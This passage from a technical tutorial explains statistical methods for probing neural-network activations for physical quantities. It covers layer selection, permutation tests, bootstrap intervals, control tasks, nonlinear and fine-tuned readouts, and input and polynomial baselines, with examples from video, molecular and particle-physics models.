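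The gap removes shared frames, but a person's gait changes little from one minute to the next, so a probe may still rely on this walker's habits. Data from a different person would be a harder test. Chen and colleagues also used a fixed penalty of 1 for every component, so differences in activation scale may explain part of the variation between components.

### Choosing the layer

Testing every layer and reporting the best score also uses the test data twice. Suppose 24 layers are equally good, and chance moves each layer's score up or down by about 0.02. If these errors were independent, the best layer would look about 0.04 better than it is. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and are scored on the same examples, so their errors tend to be correlated. The bias grows when there are few groups, and when the researcher also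 tries several tokens, averages and forms of the target.

The solution is to choose the layer in step 3, as with λ. The chosen layer may then differ between outer folds, which is a sign that the peak is not well defined. A plot of the score at every layer is still worth publishing, as long as the main reported score isn't taken from its highest point. If the trained network is scored at the best of its 24 layers, an untrained network used for comparison should be too.

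### Comparing the score with chance

With few groups, even a properly held-out R² of 0.1 may be due to chance. A *permutation null* estimates how often chance alone would produce a score at least that high. The researcher shuffles the targets among the examples, repeats the whole procedure (including the choice of λ and layer), and records the score. If k of the scores from 999 shuffles are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000.

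Elabid and colleagues shuffled the properties of their training molecules and refitted the probes. R² on the test molecules fell to about zero and was sometimes slightly negative.

The shuffle must also keep the groups intact. Shuffled energies should stay constant within each trajectory, as in the random baseline for total energy described earlier, so the researcher swaps them between whole trajectories. For a target that changes over time, the researcher can swap whole sequences of target values between trajectories of the same length.

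The null distribution can be centred well below zero. Least squares on 128 dimensions and 200 examples gives shuffled scores around −1.8, so a probe that scored −0.5 could be significantly better than chance and still useless for prediction. With a well-chosen λ the null usually lies close to zero, because tuning on the inner split selects a very strong penalty when the targets are meaningless.

This test is easy to pass, since an R² of 0.01 can be enough with thousands of videos. In control tasks, the probe instead learns arbitrary labels, which measures how much it can memorise.

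### What a negative score means

Small negative scores often come from cross-validation itself. For the five balls from the first section, with energies of 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 joules, predicting each ball's energy as the mean of the other four gives an R² of −0.56. Žliobaitė and Tatti (2016), in *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation*, trace the problem to the denominator of R², which measures deviations from the mean of all the targets, including the one being predicted, while the prediction uses only the others. The effect shrinks quickly as the number of groups grows. With one energy per trajectory and one trajectory held out at a time, predicting the training mean scores −0.11 for 20 trajectories and −0.01 for 200. Replacing the denominator with the squared error of the training mean makes this score exactly zero.

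Large negative scores usually mean that the probe has overfitted or that its predictions have the wrong scale or offset. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted a position probe on scenes in one of two drawing styles and tested it on scenes in the other, and R² fell as low as −58.8. The predictions still correlated with the true positions, at 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the new scenes, R² on the rest was 0.16 and 0.31. The activations contained information about position that carried over between styles, but the probe's predictions had the wrong scale. Reporting the correlation alongside R² makes such cases easy to recognise.

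A fold in which the target hardly varies can also produce a very negative score. If a probe's typical error is 0.1 metres per second and the speeds in one fold have a standard deviation of only 0.05, R² for that fold is −3, even though the probe is as accurate there as on the other folds. If the fold is a single trajectory with constant energy, R² for energy is undefined. Step 5 therefore computes one score from all the predictions instead of averaging the scores of separate folds.

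### Putting an interval around the score

The textbook confidence interval for R² applies to the examples used in the fit. *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) derives a standard error for unseen data, where that interval no longer holds. The spread of scores across folds is a poor substitute for this standard error because the fits are not independent. With five folds, any two training sets share three-quarters of their data.

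A more flexible method is the bootstrap. The researcher draws test examples at random with replacement to make a sample as large as the original test set, recomputes R², and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the examples come in groups, such as the states in one trajectory, the researcher again has to draw whole groups. Treating 20 trajectories of 32 states as 640 independent examples can make the interval too narrow by a factor of nearly six, the square root of 32.

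Kutluozen and colleagues compared two networks using a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples. Each resample contains the same scenes for both networks, so an unusually difficult set lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. The method can therefore reveal a reliable gap between two networks whose separate intervals overlap.

Resampling scenes accounts only for variation due to the choice of test scenes. Networks trained from different random seeds also differ, so a claim about what a kind of training produces requires several seeds, though a claim about one published model does not. For their untrained controls, Kutluozen and colleagues used five initialisations in their main comparisons and resampled these as well as the scenes. With only five initialisations, a paper can simply list all the scores.

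### From R² to physical units

R² has no units, so it doesn't tell a physicist how large the errors are. The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, does:

RMSE = σ√(1 − R²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the target on the same test data.

Suppose the test videos show balls with speeds spread evenly between 1 and 7 metres per second. Then σ is 6/√12, or 1.73 metres per second. A probe with an R² of 0.95 has an RMSE of 1.73 × √0.05, or 0.39 metres per second, which is a large error for a ball moving at 1 metre per second but a small one at 7. Raising R² from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the RMSE by more than half, to 0.17 metres per second. An R² of 0.75 still leaves an RMSE half that of always guessing the mean.

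Suppose another study uses speeds between 3 and 5 metres per second, and its probe has the same RMSE of 0.39. Its σ is only 0.58, so its R² is 0.55. The two probes are equally accurate, and their R² values of 0.95 and 0.55 differ only because the videos cover different ranges of speed. A reader who compared only the R² values would wrongly conclude that the first network represents speed much better.

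If the target is the natural logarithm of a force, an RMSE of 0.1 means the predicted force is typically off by about 10%.

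## How flexible the readout may be

A linear probe can score 0 for a quantity that the activations determine exactly. In the earlier example, that quantity is speed, and the activations hold only the velocity components v_x and v_y. A small neural network (an MLP) fitted to the same activations would learn to combine the components and score close to 1. That score would show that the activations contain the velocity, but not that the model had computed the speed, because the MLP could have done that itself.

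With enough training data, a large enough probe could even predict the speed from the raw video. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should ask which nonlinear probes to allow rather than whether to allow any. One compromise is to fix the nonlinear form in advance, as the Taylor probe does for the target. A probe for kinetic energy could use the squares and pairwise products of the activation's components. But 5,120 components have about 13 million squares and products, so the researcher would first have to project the activation onto a few directions.

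### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, proposed a way to measure how much of its score a probe could get by memorising. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the *control task*, they gave each word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred, so "walk" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label, which also works on the test sentences because they contain many of the same words. *Selectivity* is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task.

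Hewitt and Liang report that an MLP probe on activations from the language model ELMo reached 97.3% accuracy on the real task and 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Linear probes were more selective at similar accuracy. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but much less selective.

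For a physical example, suppose 40 objects appear in a set of videos, and the activations for each object contain ten numbers that identify it and are the same in every clip. A researcher probes for mass, and all 40 objects appear in both the training and the test clips. For the control task, the researcher shuffles the 40 masses among the objects.

| Probe | Features | R², true masses | R², shuffled masses | Selectivity |
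|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Linear plus squares and products | 65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The 0.90 is an assumption, but the other scores follow from the set-up. On shuffled masses, the linear probe averages p/(n − 1) = 10/39, or 0.26, even on new clips, because the new clips show the same 40 objects. The second probe has 65 features, so it can fit any 40 masses exactly, including shuffled ones. Its higher score is therefore not evidence that the activations encode mass. Where there are enough objects, testing the probe on objects left out of training is a more direct solution.

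A control task can overturn a result. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) fitted MLP probes to six language models on twelve tasks, including naming an object's colour. On the colour task, the right answer was among the probe's top ten predictions in 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. The same kind of probe trained on shuffled answers reached 88% to 99%, so the study rejected the apparent success on all six models.

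In physical data, a probe can often exploit time. If balls roll down a ramp from rest, the frame number alone predicts their speed fairly well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning helps predict its label. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so the control probe can learn only how the labels depend on position. For the ramp, a researcher would shuffle the speeds among clips at the same frame. Selectivity would then measure how well the probe distinguishes fast balls from slow ones at the same moment.

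Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. If 40 numbers identified each object instead of ten, even a linear probe could fit the shuffled masses exactly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of those tested, but its other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe itself can learn random labels.

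*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task can differ too much from the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same part of speech, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. Giving each object one shuffled value is therefore a reasonable control for mass, which is constant, but a poor one for speed.

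### Linear, MLP and attention-based probes on video models

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* compares three readouts of the same frozen activations. Two of them, a linear probe and an MLP, receive the average over all tokens. The third, an attention-based probe, is a small transformer that receives every token separately, so it can compare different moments and places in the clip.

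The probes predicted whether clips were physically possible. In the MVP benchmark, clips come in nearly identical pairs, one possible and one impossible, and a pair counts as correct only if the probe classifies both clips correctly. Random guessing would score 25%. In IntPhys2, each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and a scene counts as correct only if both possible clips receive higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random scores would do this in one scene in six, or 17%.

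| Model | MVP: linear | MVP: MLP | MVP: attention | IntPhys2: linear | IntPhys2: MLP | IntPhys2: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 45.8% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9% | 86.3% | 94.4% | 38.6% | 54.2% | 66.0% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2% | 71.9% | 92.5% | 36.6% | 39.9% | 58.8% |
| VideoMAE | 35.8% | 64.7% | 91.9% | 31.4% | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0% | 66.4% | 89.9% | 51.0% | 47.7% | 58.8% |
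| LTX-Video | 50.2% | 68.6% | 83.0% | 49.7% | 45.1% | 48.4% |

On MVP, replacing the linear probe with an MLP added 18 to 40 points. Both receive the same averaged activation, so the gain comes from the nonlinear readout. The attention-based probe added another 7 to 27 points, which could come from its different kind of network, its access to information that averaging removes, or both. On IntPhys2, the MLP was better than the linear probe for three models and worse for the other three, but with only 51 test scenes, differences of a few points are weak evidence that either probe is better.

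The choice of probe can reverse the ranking of the models. LTX-Video, a video generator, has the highest linear score on MVP and the lowest attention-based score. VideoMAE goes from last to first on IntPhys2. A claim that one video model represents physics better than another therefore has to specify the probe.

The researchers also retrained the attention-based probe on random labels, shuffling them within each MVP pair and each IntPhys2 scene. Accuracy on individual MVP clips fell to about 50%, and they conclude that the original scores don't come from the probe's capacity alone. But they shuffled only the training labels, and the test clips came from different pairs and scenes, so a probe of any capacity would fall to chance, as would a large network trained directly on the pixels. The test can detect leaks between training and test data, but it can't measure how much of the computation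 the probe does. Hewitt and Liang's control differs in that the words a probe memorises during training also appear in the test set.

### Nonlinear probes after linear removal

Flexible probes cause a problem when a researcher has first subtracted a confounding variable from the activations. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) wanted to know how much networks that predict molecular properties represent about how a molecule's atoms are arranged, beyond which atoms it contains. He took the activations for 2,000 small organic molecules and described each molecule's composition by its number of atoms and its fractions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine. He then used linear regression to predict each activation component from these six numbers and kept only the residuals.

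As a check, he then probed the remainders for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression scored about −0.003, while gradient-boosted trees scored between 0.68 and 0.95. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

The trees succeeded because removing composition linearly leaves nonlinear traces of it. Suppose composition is a single number c, and one activation component equals c³.

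| | Molecule 1 | Molecule 2 | Molecule 3 | Molecule 4 | Molecule 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition c | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation c³ | −8 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Best linear fit, 3.4c | −6.8 | −3.4 | 0 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Remainder | −1.2 | 2.4 | 0 | −2.4 | 1.2 |

The remainder has no correlation with c, so a linear probe for c scores 0. But all five remainders are different, so each one identifies its molecule's composition. A decision tree can separate them with a few thresholds and assign the right c to each.

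Repeated formulas probably made this easier. Of the 2,000 molecules, 1,931 share their formula with at least one other, and they have only 150 formulas between them. If the cross-validation folds split the molecules at random, the trees could often match a test molecule to training molecules with the same formula and output their mass. Keeping all molecules with the same formula in one fold would test whether this helped.

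The ridge probe was almost bound to score about zero, because average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions and the subtraction makes the remainders uncorrelated with every fraction. The score therefore doesn't show that the subtraction removed all information about composition. A linear probe for another property could still use nonlinear functions of composition left in the remainders, and Steier acknowledges that his method would count these as geometry.

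The same problem affects his interpretation of ANI-2x, a network trained to predict molecular energies. The probes' target was the HOMO–LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest filled electron orbital and its lowest empty one. On the remainders, a linear probe scored 0.33 and an MLP scored 0.78, which he takes as evidence of rich geometric information in nonlinear form. But composition alone linearly explains 0.39 of the variance in the gap, so a probe whose predictions were uncorrelated with composition could score at most 0.61. The MLP scored higher than that, so it must have recovered some of the composition too. The linear and MLP scores also come from different versions of the subtraction.

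Before using a flexible probe on such remainders, researchers should check whether it can still recover the variable that was supposed to have been removed. Comparing molecules with the same formula is safer, because composition can't distinguish them.

### When a linear readout should work

The bound on a linear probe's error from *The Observer Effect in World Models*, mentioned earlier, can be written as a formula. Let x be the state of the system, s the physical quantity, and Δs its change over one time step. For the best fixed matrix W,

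E‖Wh − Δs‖² ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴),

where E is the average over examples, ε is the network's mean squared error in predicting the next state, K is the fastest rate at which the gradient of s changes with x, Δt is the length of the step, and C₁ and C₂ are constants.

The derivation makes two linear approximations. Over a short step, Δs is roughly the local gradient of s times the change in x. The network's predicted change in x is roughly a matrix J times the activation h. Multiplying the average gradient by J gives one fixed probe. Its error grows if the network predicts the change in x badly or if the local gradient is often far from the average.

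The bound holds only under several assumptions:

- The quantity is a smooth function of the state, and its gradient is bounded.
- The network predicts the next state by adding an update g(h) to the current one, and g(0) = 0.
- The updates have a limited size.
- The function g is close to linear. The derivation drops the nonlinear part of g, although a network could predict the next state perfectly with a strongly nonlinear g.

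Even when these conditions hold, the bound can be too loose to be useful. For a force of 1/r², K is at least 6/r⁴, or 60,000 at a distance of 0.1, so with a few close passes the bound would allow a very large error. The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that a probe must fail on a network that predicts badly. It also applies to the change in a quantity, whereas the experiments probe the quantity's value at the next step.

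### Fine-tuned readouts

Another option is to fine-tune the network, which means retraining it to output the quantity. This gives the readout far more freedom than any probe on frozen activations. *The Observer Effect in World Models* compares several readouts of the force vector from a 109-million-parameter transformer trained to predict orbits. The table shows their results on 50 test sets outside the training distribution.

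| Readout | Correlation with the true force | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| MLP on frozen activations | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The frozen activations thus supported good predictions of the force, but after full fine-tuning the network's own predictions were almost unrelated to it. Fine-tuning also changed the deeper layers substantially. Among the neurons that changed most, the highest correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the highest correlations with mass stayed the same. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning overwrites the physical information it is supposed to measure.

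The training data may explain much of the failure. All the fine-tuning examples had a star of the same mass, but the linear probe's data came from the more varied pre-training distribution. A fairer comparison would use the same trajectories for both. Fitting a new linear probe to the fine-tuned activations would also test more directly whether the information is gone, since a quantity once encoded in single neurons can become encoded in combinations of many.

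Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. On simulated supernovae, the networks predicted the next state poorly, and linear probes for internal energy reached correlations of at most about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task during fine-tuning. On simulated turbulent gas, fine-tuning made little difference: the correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the frozen network. A fine-tuned network's score can therefore be higher or lower than the original activations support, and it mainly measures how well the network can learn the new task.

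### Whether wider activations have an advantage

A wider network gives a linear probe more weights, and so more freedom to fit the data. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affected its results. It probed image models for the distance (measured by redshift), stellar mass and star formation rate of 45,000 galaxies, and grouped 19 of the models by width (384, 768, 1,024 or 1,280 numbers). Average scores did not differ significantly between the groups, with p = 0.46 for images from the ground-based Hyper Suprime-Cam and p = 0.31 for images from the James Webb Space Telescope.

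With only 19 models, this test could easily miss a moderate effect. Scores also vary a lot among models of the same width. The large versions of DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 both have 1,024 numbers per activation, but for stellar mass in the Webb images, DINOv3 scored 0.63 and V-JEPA 2 scored 0.78.

The number of galaxies is more reassuring, because each probe was fitted to about 40,500 of them. With that many, 1,280 random numbers would explain only about 3% of the variance in the training targets by chance, and none of the variance in new galaxies. Steier fitted each probe to only 1,600 molecules, using activations with between 128 and 1,008 numbers. Without a penalty, the widest activations could explain 63% of the training variance by chance. When he reduced all the activations to their 128 largest principal components, the ranking of the networks stayed the same. This reduction gives every probe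 the same number of weights, although it may discard low-variance directions that matter.

A wider activation vector can improve a probe's score on new data even when overfitting is negligible, because each extra activation is another function of the input that the regression can use. This is true even in a network with random weights.

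## Baselines fitted to the model's input

An input baseline is the same regression fitted to the network's input. It is most obviously needed when a probe succeeds in the earliest layers. Joseph and colleagues could read the speed of a ball from the first layers of their video encoders, but that score alone doesn't show whether those layers extracted the speed or whether a weighted sum of the raw video patches would also have given it.

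### Changing only the features

A fair baseline differs from the probe in its features and in nothing else:

- It uses the same examples and the same folds, so an unusually hard test video lowers both scores.
- It averages over the same tokens and time steps as the probe.
- It uses the same kind of regression, but with its own penalty λ, because the inputs and the activations have different scales.
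- It receives everything the network receives and nothing more. If a model sees only an oscillator's trajectory, a regression on the true mass has information that the model would have to infer.

Input baselines come in three strengths. The weakest is a linear regression on the raw inputs, such as the regression on N, B and D in the digit task of Darade and Thorat. A polynomial baseline adds products of the inputs. The strongest usually uses descriptors that specialists in the field already compute from the same data, such as the lowest pressure on a weather map. A probe that outscores the linear regression may still score below a textbook formula, so researchers should report the strongest baseline they can build as well as the most convenient one.

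### A raw-input baseline for video generators

Kneifl and colleagues built a careful baseline of the weakest kind for Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, three diffusion models that generate video by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The researchers simulated 200 videos for each of three scenarios: a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball thrown through the air under gravity that varies between videos. They compressed each clip, added a known amount of noise, ran it once through the frozen model and recorded the activations.

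They repeated this at six noise levels, from −40 decibels, where the noise is about 100 times as strong as the signal, to +16 decibels, where the signal is about six times as strong as the noise. At every level, the models also receive a clean copy of the first frame.

For the baseline, Kneifl and colleagues joined the noisy clip to the clean first frame, averaged the result over the same tokens as the activations, and fitted the same ridge regression with the same five folds, never splitting a video between folds. They also refitted every probe 50 times on targets shuffled across videos. The mean R² was −0.056, so the procedure does not produce high scores by itself. They averaged their main results over ten layers instead of reporting the best layer. Reporting the best layer would have favoured the activations, since the input has only one version.

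The table gives scores at the middle noise level (0 decibels), where signal and noise are equally strong. For these scores, the probes read only the tokens on or near the ball. Each baseline score is the probe's score minus the reported gain.

| Quantity | Wan: activations | Wan: input | CogVideoX: activations | CogVideoX: input | Open-Sora: activations | Open-Sora: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
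| Speed of rolling ball | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gravity | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Launch angle | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Angle between colliding balls' paths | 0.54 | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mass of rolling ball | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

In Wan, the probes score about equally well for speed and gravity, but the input alone supports most of the speed score and little of the gravity score. As the input gets cleaner, the gain over the baseline shrinks further for the rolling ball's speed and direction. For gravity and launch angle, the gain is still 0.40 to 0.69 in all three models at the cleanest level. The models differ on the angle at which two balls approach each other. The gain is 0.47 for Wan and 0.30 for CogVideoX, but Open-Sora scores 0.05 below its baseline, so the probe gives no evidence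 that it represents the angle in a linearly readable form.

At the noisiest level, the baseline scores at chance for every quantity, but linear probes can already recover speed and direction from the activations of Wan and CogVideoX. The activations are computed only from the input, so the input must contain this information. Wan's compressed clip covers 131,040 positions in space and time, and a network can combine weak signals from many of them in ways that a plain average cannot. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the models construct the information and don't inherit it from the input, but this is true only of its linear form.

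### What the choice of tokens does to the baseline

The tokens on the ball make up only 1% to 2% of the total, but probes usually predict better from them than from all tokens together. The difference is largest for gravity, where the probe on Wan scores 0.92 on the ball's tokens and 0.13 on the average over the whole clip. Kneifl and colleagues also probed patches of the same size on the opposite side of the frame. Scores dropped sharply when the patch stayed still. When it mirrored the ball's motion, the probes could still recover some information about direction, possibly because the patch's movement reveals the ball's path. For the total momentum and total kinetic energy of two colliding balls, averaging over all tokens worked better in every model.

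The choice of tokens can also weaken the baseline. For the mass of the rolling ball, the probe on Wan scores 0.96 whether it uses tokens from the ball or from the whole clip, but its gain over the baseline is 0.68 on the ball and only 0.03 over the whole clip. This is probably because the patch's radius is always 1.5 times the ball's, so its average looks much the same for a small ball and a large one. An average over the whole frame depends on how much of it the ball covers. All the balls have the same density, so mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, and a linear regression on the radius alone would score 0.97.

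Using the same tokens for both regressions is therefore not always enough. It is safer to compare the best probe with the best baseline across all choices of tokens. In that comparison, the gain for mass in Wan falls to 0.03, while the gain for gravity stays at 0.65.

The gravity scores in the first section come from a single-frame comparison with several increasingly strong baselines. A probe fitted to one frame of pixels can predict neither speed nor gravity. A probe fitted to one frame of the clean compressed clip can partly predict speed, because that frame combines about four real frames (eight in CogVideoX, which combines compressed frames in pairs). A probe fitted to the activations at the same frame predicts both much better.

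In the collision videos, a probe can predict a ball's speed after the collision from tokens of earlier frames, with 80% of the usual score in Wan and about half in the other two models. Kneifl and colleagues call this anticipation, but attention in these models covers the whole clip, so a token from before the collision can draw on the frames after it.

The baseline has one disadvantage that the activations don't share. For a constant quantity such as gravity, it reads an average over time, so it can't compare one moment with another. Comparing moments is all that gravity requires. If a side view shows the ball at heights z₁, z₂ and z₃, separated by equal intervals τ, then

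g = (2z₂ − z₁ − z₃)/τ².

This is a weighted sum, so a linear regression on three tracked heights would score 1. The large gains for gravity show that the transformers gather information about motion and make it readable at the ball, but not that gravity is hard to get from the video.

### Polynomials of the inputs

With n inputs, the number of features in a polynomial baseline of degree d, including the constant, is

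C(n + d, d) = (n + d)! / (n! d!).

The formula counts the products of d factors, where each factor is one of the n inputs or 1, with repeats allowed and order ignored. Two inputs x and v at degree 2 give C(4, 2) = 6 features: 1, x, v, x², xv and v².

The physics often determines what degree of polynomial the baseline needs. *The Objective Decides* (2026) includes a system of two equal masses joined by a spring. Their total momentum is v₁ + v₂, which a linear baseline recovers exactly. Their energy is ½(v₁² + v₂²) + ½(x₁ − x₂)², which needs degree 2. If the masses and the spring's stiffness also vary between examples, momentum needs degree 2 and energy needs degree 3. Comparing probes for both quantities with a linear baseline would make the network's encoding of energy look more impressive than its encoding of momentum.

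Two sets of inputs can also be compared using equally flexible regressions. *To predict or to persist* (2026), a study of a small quantum system used to process time series, fitted ridge regressions to products of the system's measurements. With all 57 measurements, products up to degree 2 gave 1,710 features, excluding the constant. For a regression on only six of the measurements, the study raised the maximum degree to 7, which gave 1,715 features. It also rescaled every feature to a common range. Without rescaling, a ridge penalty shrinks the contribution of small-valued features most.

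### The energy of an oscillator, worked in full

Suppose a transformer receives the mass m, spring stiffness k, position x and velocity v of an oscillator, and a researcher probes it for the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

Across the examples, x and v are standard normal, m and k are uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, and all four are independent. The probe scores 0.90.

To find the baselines, split the kinetic energy into parts that are uncorrelated with one another. The averages of m and v² are both 1, so

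½mv² = ½[1 + (m − 1) + (v² − 1) + (m − 1)(v² − 1)].

The variance of m is 1/12. The variance of v² is 2, because the average of v⁴ is 3 for a standard normal variable. The last part is a product of two independent quantities with mean zero, so its variance is 2 × 1/12 = 1/6. Inside the brackets, the total is

1/12 + 2 + 1/6 = 27/12.

The spring term splits in the same way, with k and x in place of m and v, so each part accounts for the same share of the variance of E as it does of the variance of the kinetic energy alone.

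| Parts of the energy | Degree | Share of the variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| m − 1 and k − 1 | 1 | 1/27 = 0.037 | 0.037 |
| v² − 1 and x² − 1 | 2 | 24/27 = 0.889 | 0.926 |
| (m − 1)(v² − 1) and (k − 1)(x² − 1) | 3 | 2/27 = 0.074 | 1 |

The running totals are the R² values of the best linear, quadratic and cubic predictors. A linear regression can use only m and k, because the energy stays the same when v or x changes sign. A quadratic regression adds v² and x². It can't predict any of the parts in the last row, because they are uncorrelated with every product of degree 2 or less. For example, (m − 1)(v² − 1) is uncorrelated with mv because mv changes sign with v. A cubic regression includes mv² and kx², so it reproduces the energy exactly. The three baselines have 5, 15 and 35 features.

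The probe's score of 0.90 is far above the linear baseline of 0.037 but below the quadratic baseline of 0.926. A paper that reported only the linear baseline could claim a gain of 0.86, although adding the quadratic baseline's ten extra features would eliminate that gain. Even a regression on v² and x² alone scores 0.889, so a probe could reach 0.90 even if the activations held almost no information about the mass or the spring.

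The cubic baseline is exact here, so no probe can beat it. The same holds whenever the quantity is a polynomial of the inputs, and a probe can then show at most that the network has already computed part of that polynomial. In this case, the network has computed slightly less of it than a quadratic regression would.

The choice of examples also affects the baselines. If m and k are always 1, the quadratic baseline scores 1, so no probe can beat it. If they range from 0 to 2, the linear baseline rises to 0.111 and the quadratic one falls to 0.778, so a probe that scores 0.90 beats both. A researcher who generates the data can calculate these baselines before training anything.

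### What polynomials handle badly

Polynomial approximations of some common physical formulas improve slowly as the degree rises. The table gives the best possible R² at each degree. The two components of velocity are independent standard normal variables, and the distance r is spread evenly from 0.1 to 3.6, the range of the planetary orbits described earlier.

| Target | Inputs | Degree 1 | Degree 3 | Degree 5 | Degree 7 |
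|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, √(v_x² + v_y²) | v_x, v_y | 0 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Cosine of the direction of motion | v_x, v_y | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Inverse-square force, 1/r² | r | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Polynomials have the least trouble approximating roots. How well they approximate a ratio depends on its denominator. A polynomial can approximate 1/m closely when m stays between 0.5 and 1.5, but it fits 1/r² poorly at small r, where 1/r² rises steeply.

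*Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) uses probes that predict an angle's sine and cosine, which avoids the jump at 360°. However, the cosine of a direction is v_x/√(v_x² + v_y²), and a polynomial can only approximate this ratio and square root. A polynomial baseline of degree 7 still misses 6% of the variance, so a probe that scores 0.95 for direction would beat it, but a baseline given that expression as its single feature would score 1.

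A minimum is even harder for a baseline to fit when it is taken over many possible groupings, because its formula changes whenever a different grouping becomes the best. A quadratic baseline already scores 0.97 on the smaller of two independent standard normal numbers. But some quantities in particle physics depend on the best way to divide a jet's particles into two groups, and 50 particles can be divided in more than 500 trillion ways.

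The other problem is the number of features. A jet of 200 particles with seven numbers each has 1,400 inputs, which give 982,101 features at degree 2 and about 459 million at degree 3. Wan divides a clip into 32,760 tokens, so even one number per token would give over 500 million features at degree 2. High degrees can cause overfitting, according to the documentation of scikit-learn, whose PolynomialFeatures tool builds these products. A badly overfitted baseline has a low score on new data, which makes the probe look better than it should.

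One remedy is to reduce the dimension of the inputs first. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) tested how well polynomials of up to degree 7 imitate parts of the language model GPT-2. Before forming the polynomials, it reduced each input vector to its 50 largest principal components, which kept over 95% of the variance. It then fitted a ridge regression on 70% of the tokens and scored it on the rest. Fifty components give 1,326 features at degree 2, but including all products up to degree 7 would give 264 million, so the study presumably left most of them out at the higher degrees. With video, this reduction may also discard a small ball, because the ball contributes little to the variance of the pixels.

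### Descriptors from the field

Specialists have often solved the problem of too many features already. For jets, *Energy flow polynomials* (2017) builds each feature as a sum over all the particles, so the number of features doesn't depend on how many there are. Each feature corresponds to a small diagram of dots and lines. A dot stands for a particle's share z of the jet's momentum, and a line for the angle θ between two particles. Two dots joined by two lines give

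Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ θᵢⱼ²,

which for a narrow jet is about twice the squared mass divided by the squared momentum. The degree is the number of lines. There are exactly 1,000 such features up to degree 7, whether the jet has ten particles or 200, and their values don't depend on the order in which the particles are listed.

The study fitted plain least squares to these features on 150,000 simulated jets of each of three types and tested the fit on another 50,000. The types were ordinary jets (usually one core), jets from W bosons (two cores) and jets from top quarks (three cores). With features up to degree 7, the predictions correlated above 0.98 with the true values of the jet's mass (divided by its momentum) and its 2-subjettiness. 2-subjettiness is small when the particles lie close to two axes, and computing it involves assigning each particle to the nearer axis. So linear combinations of these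 features can approximate both the root in the mass and the minimum over groupings in the 2-subjettiness.

The baselines did much worse on the ratio of 2-subjettiness to 1-subjettiness in ordinary jets, which they fitted less well than the number of particles. In a jet with one narrow core, the denominator can be close to zero. The ratio was easy to predict for W and top jets. A probe for this ratio could therefore beat the baseline clearly on ordinary jets but barely on top jets, even if it was equally accurate on both.

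The study also fitted three quantities whose exact formulas in terms of the features are known, and recovered the coefficients to within a millionth. This test takes little effort for any baseline, and without it a bug that lowers the baseline's score would look like a success for the network.

A thousand features can still be too many for a small dataset. In *Power Counting Energy Flow Polynomials*, Cal, Thaler and Waalewijn (2022) discarded many features using physical arguments about which ones can be large. They found no loss of performance in predicting jet properties or in telling quark jets from gluon jets.

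Other fields have their own standard descriptors, such as composition statistics for crystals, fingerprints for molecules and simple text features for place names.

### Cyclones: two numbers from the weather map

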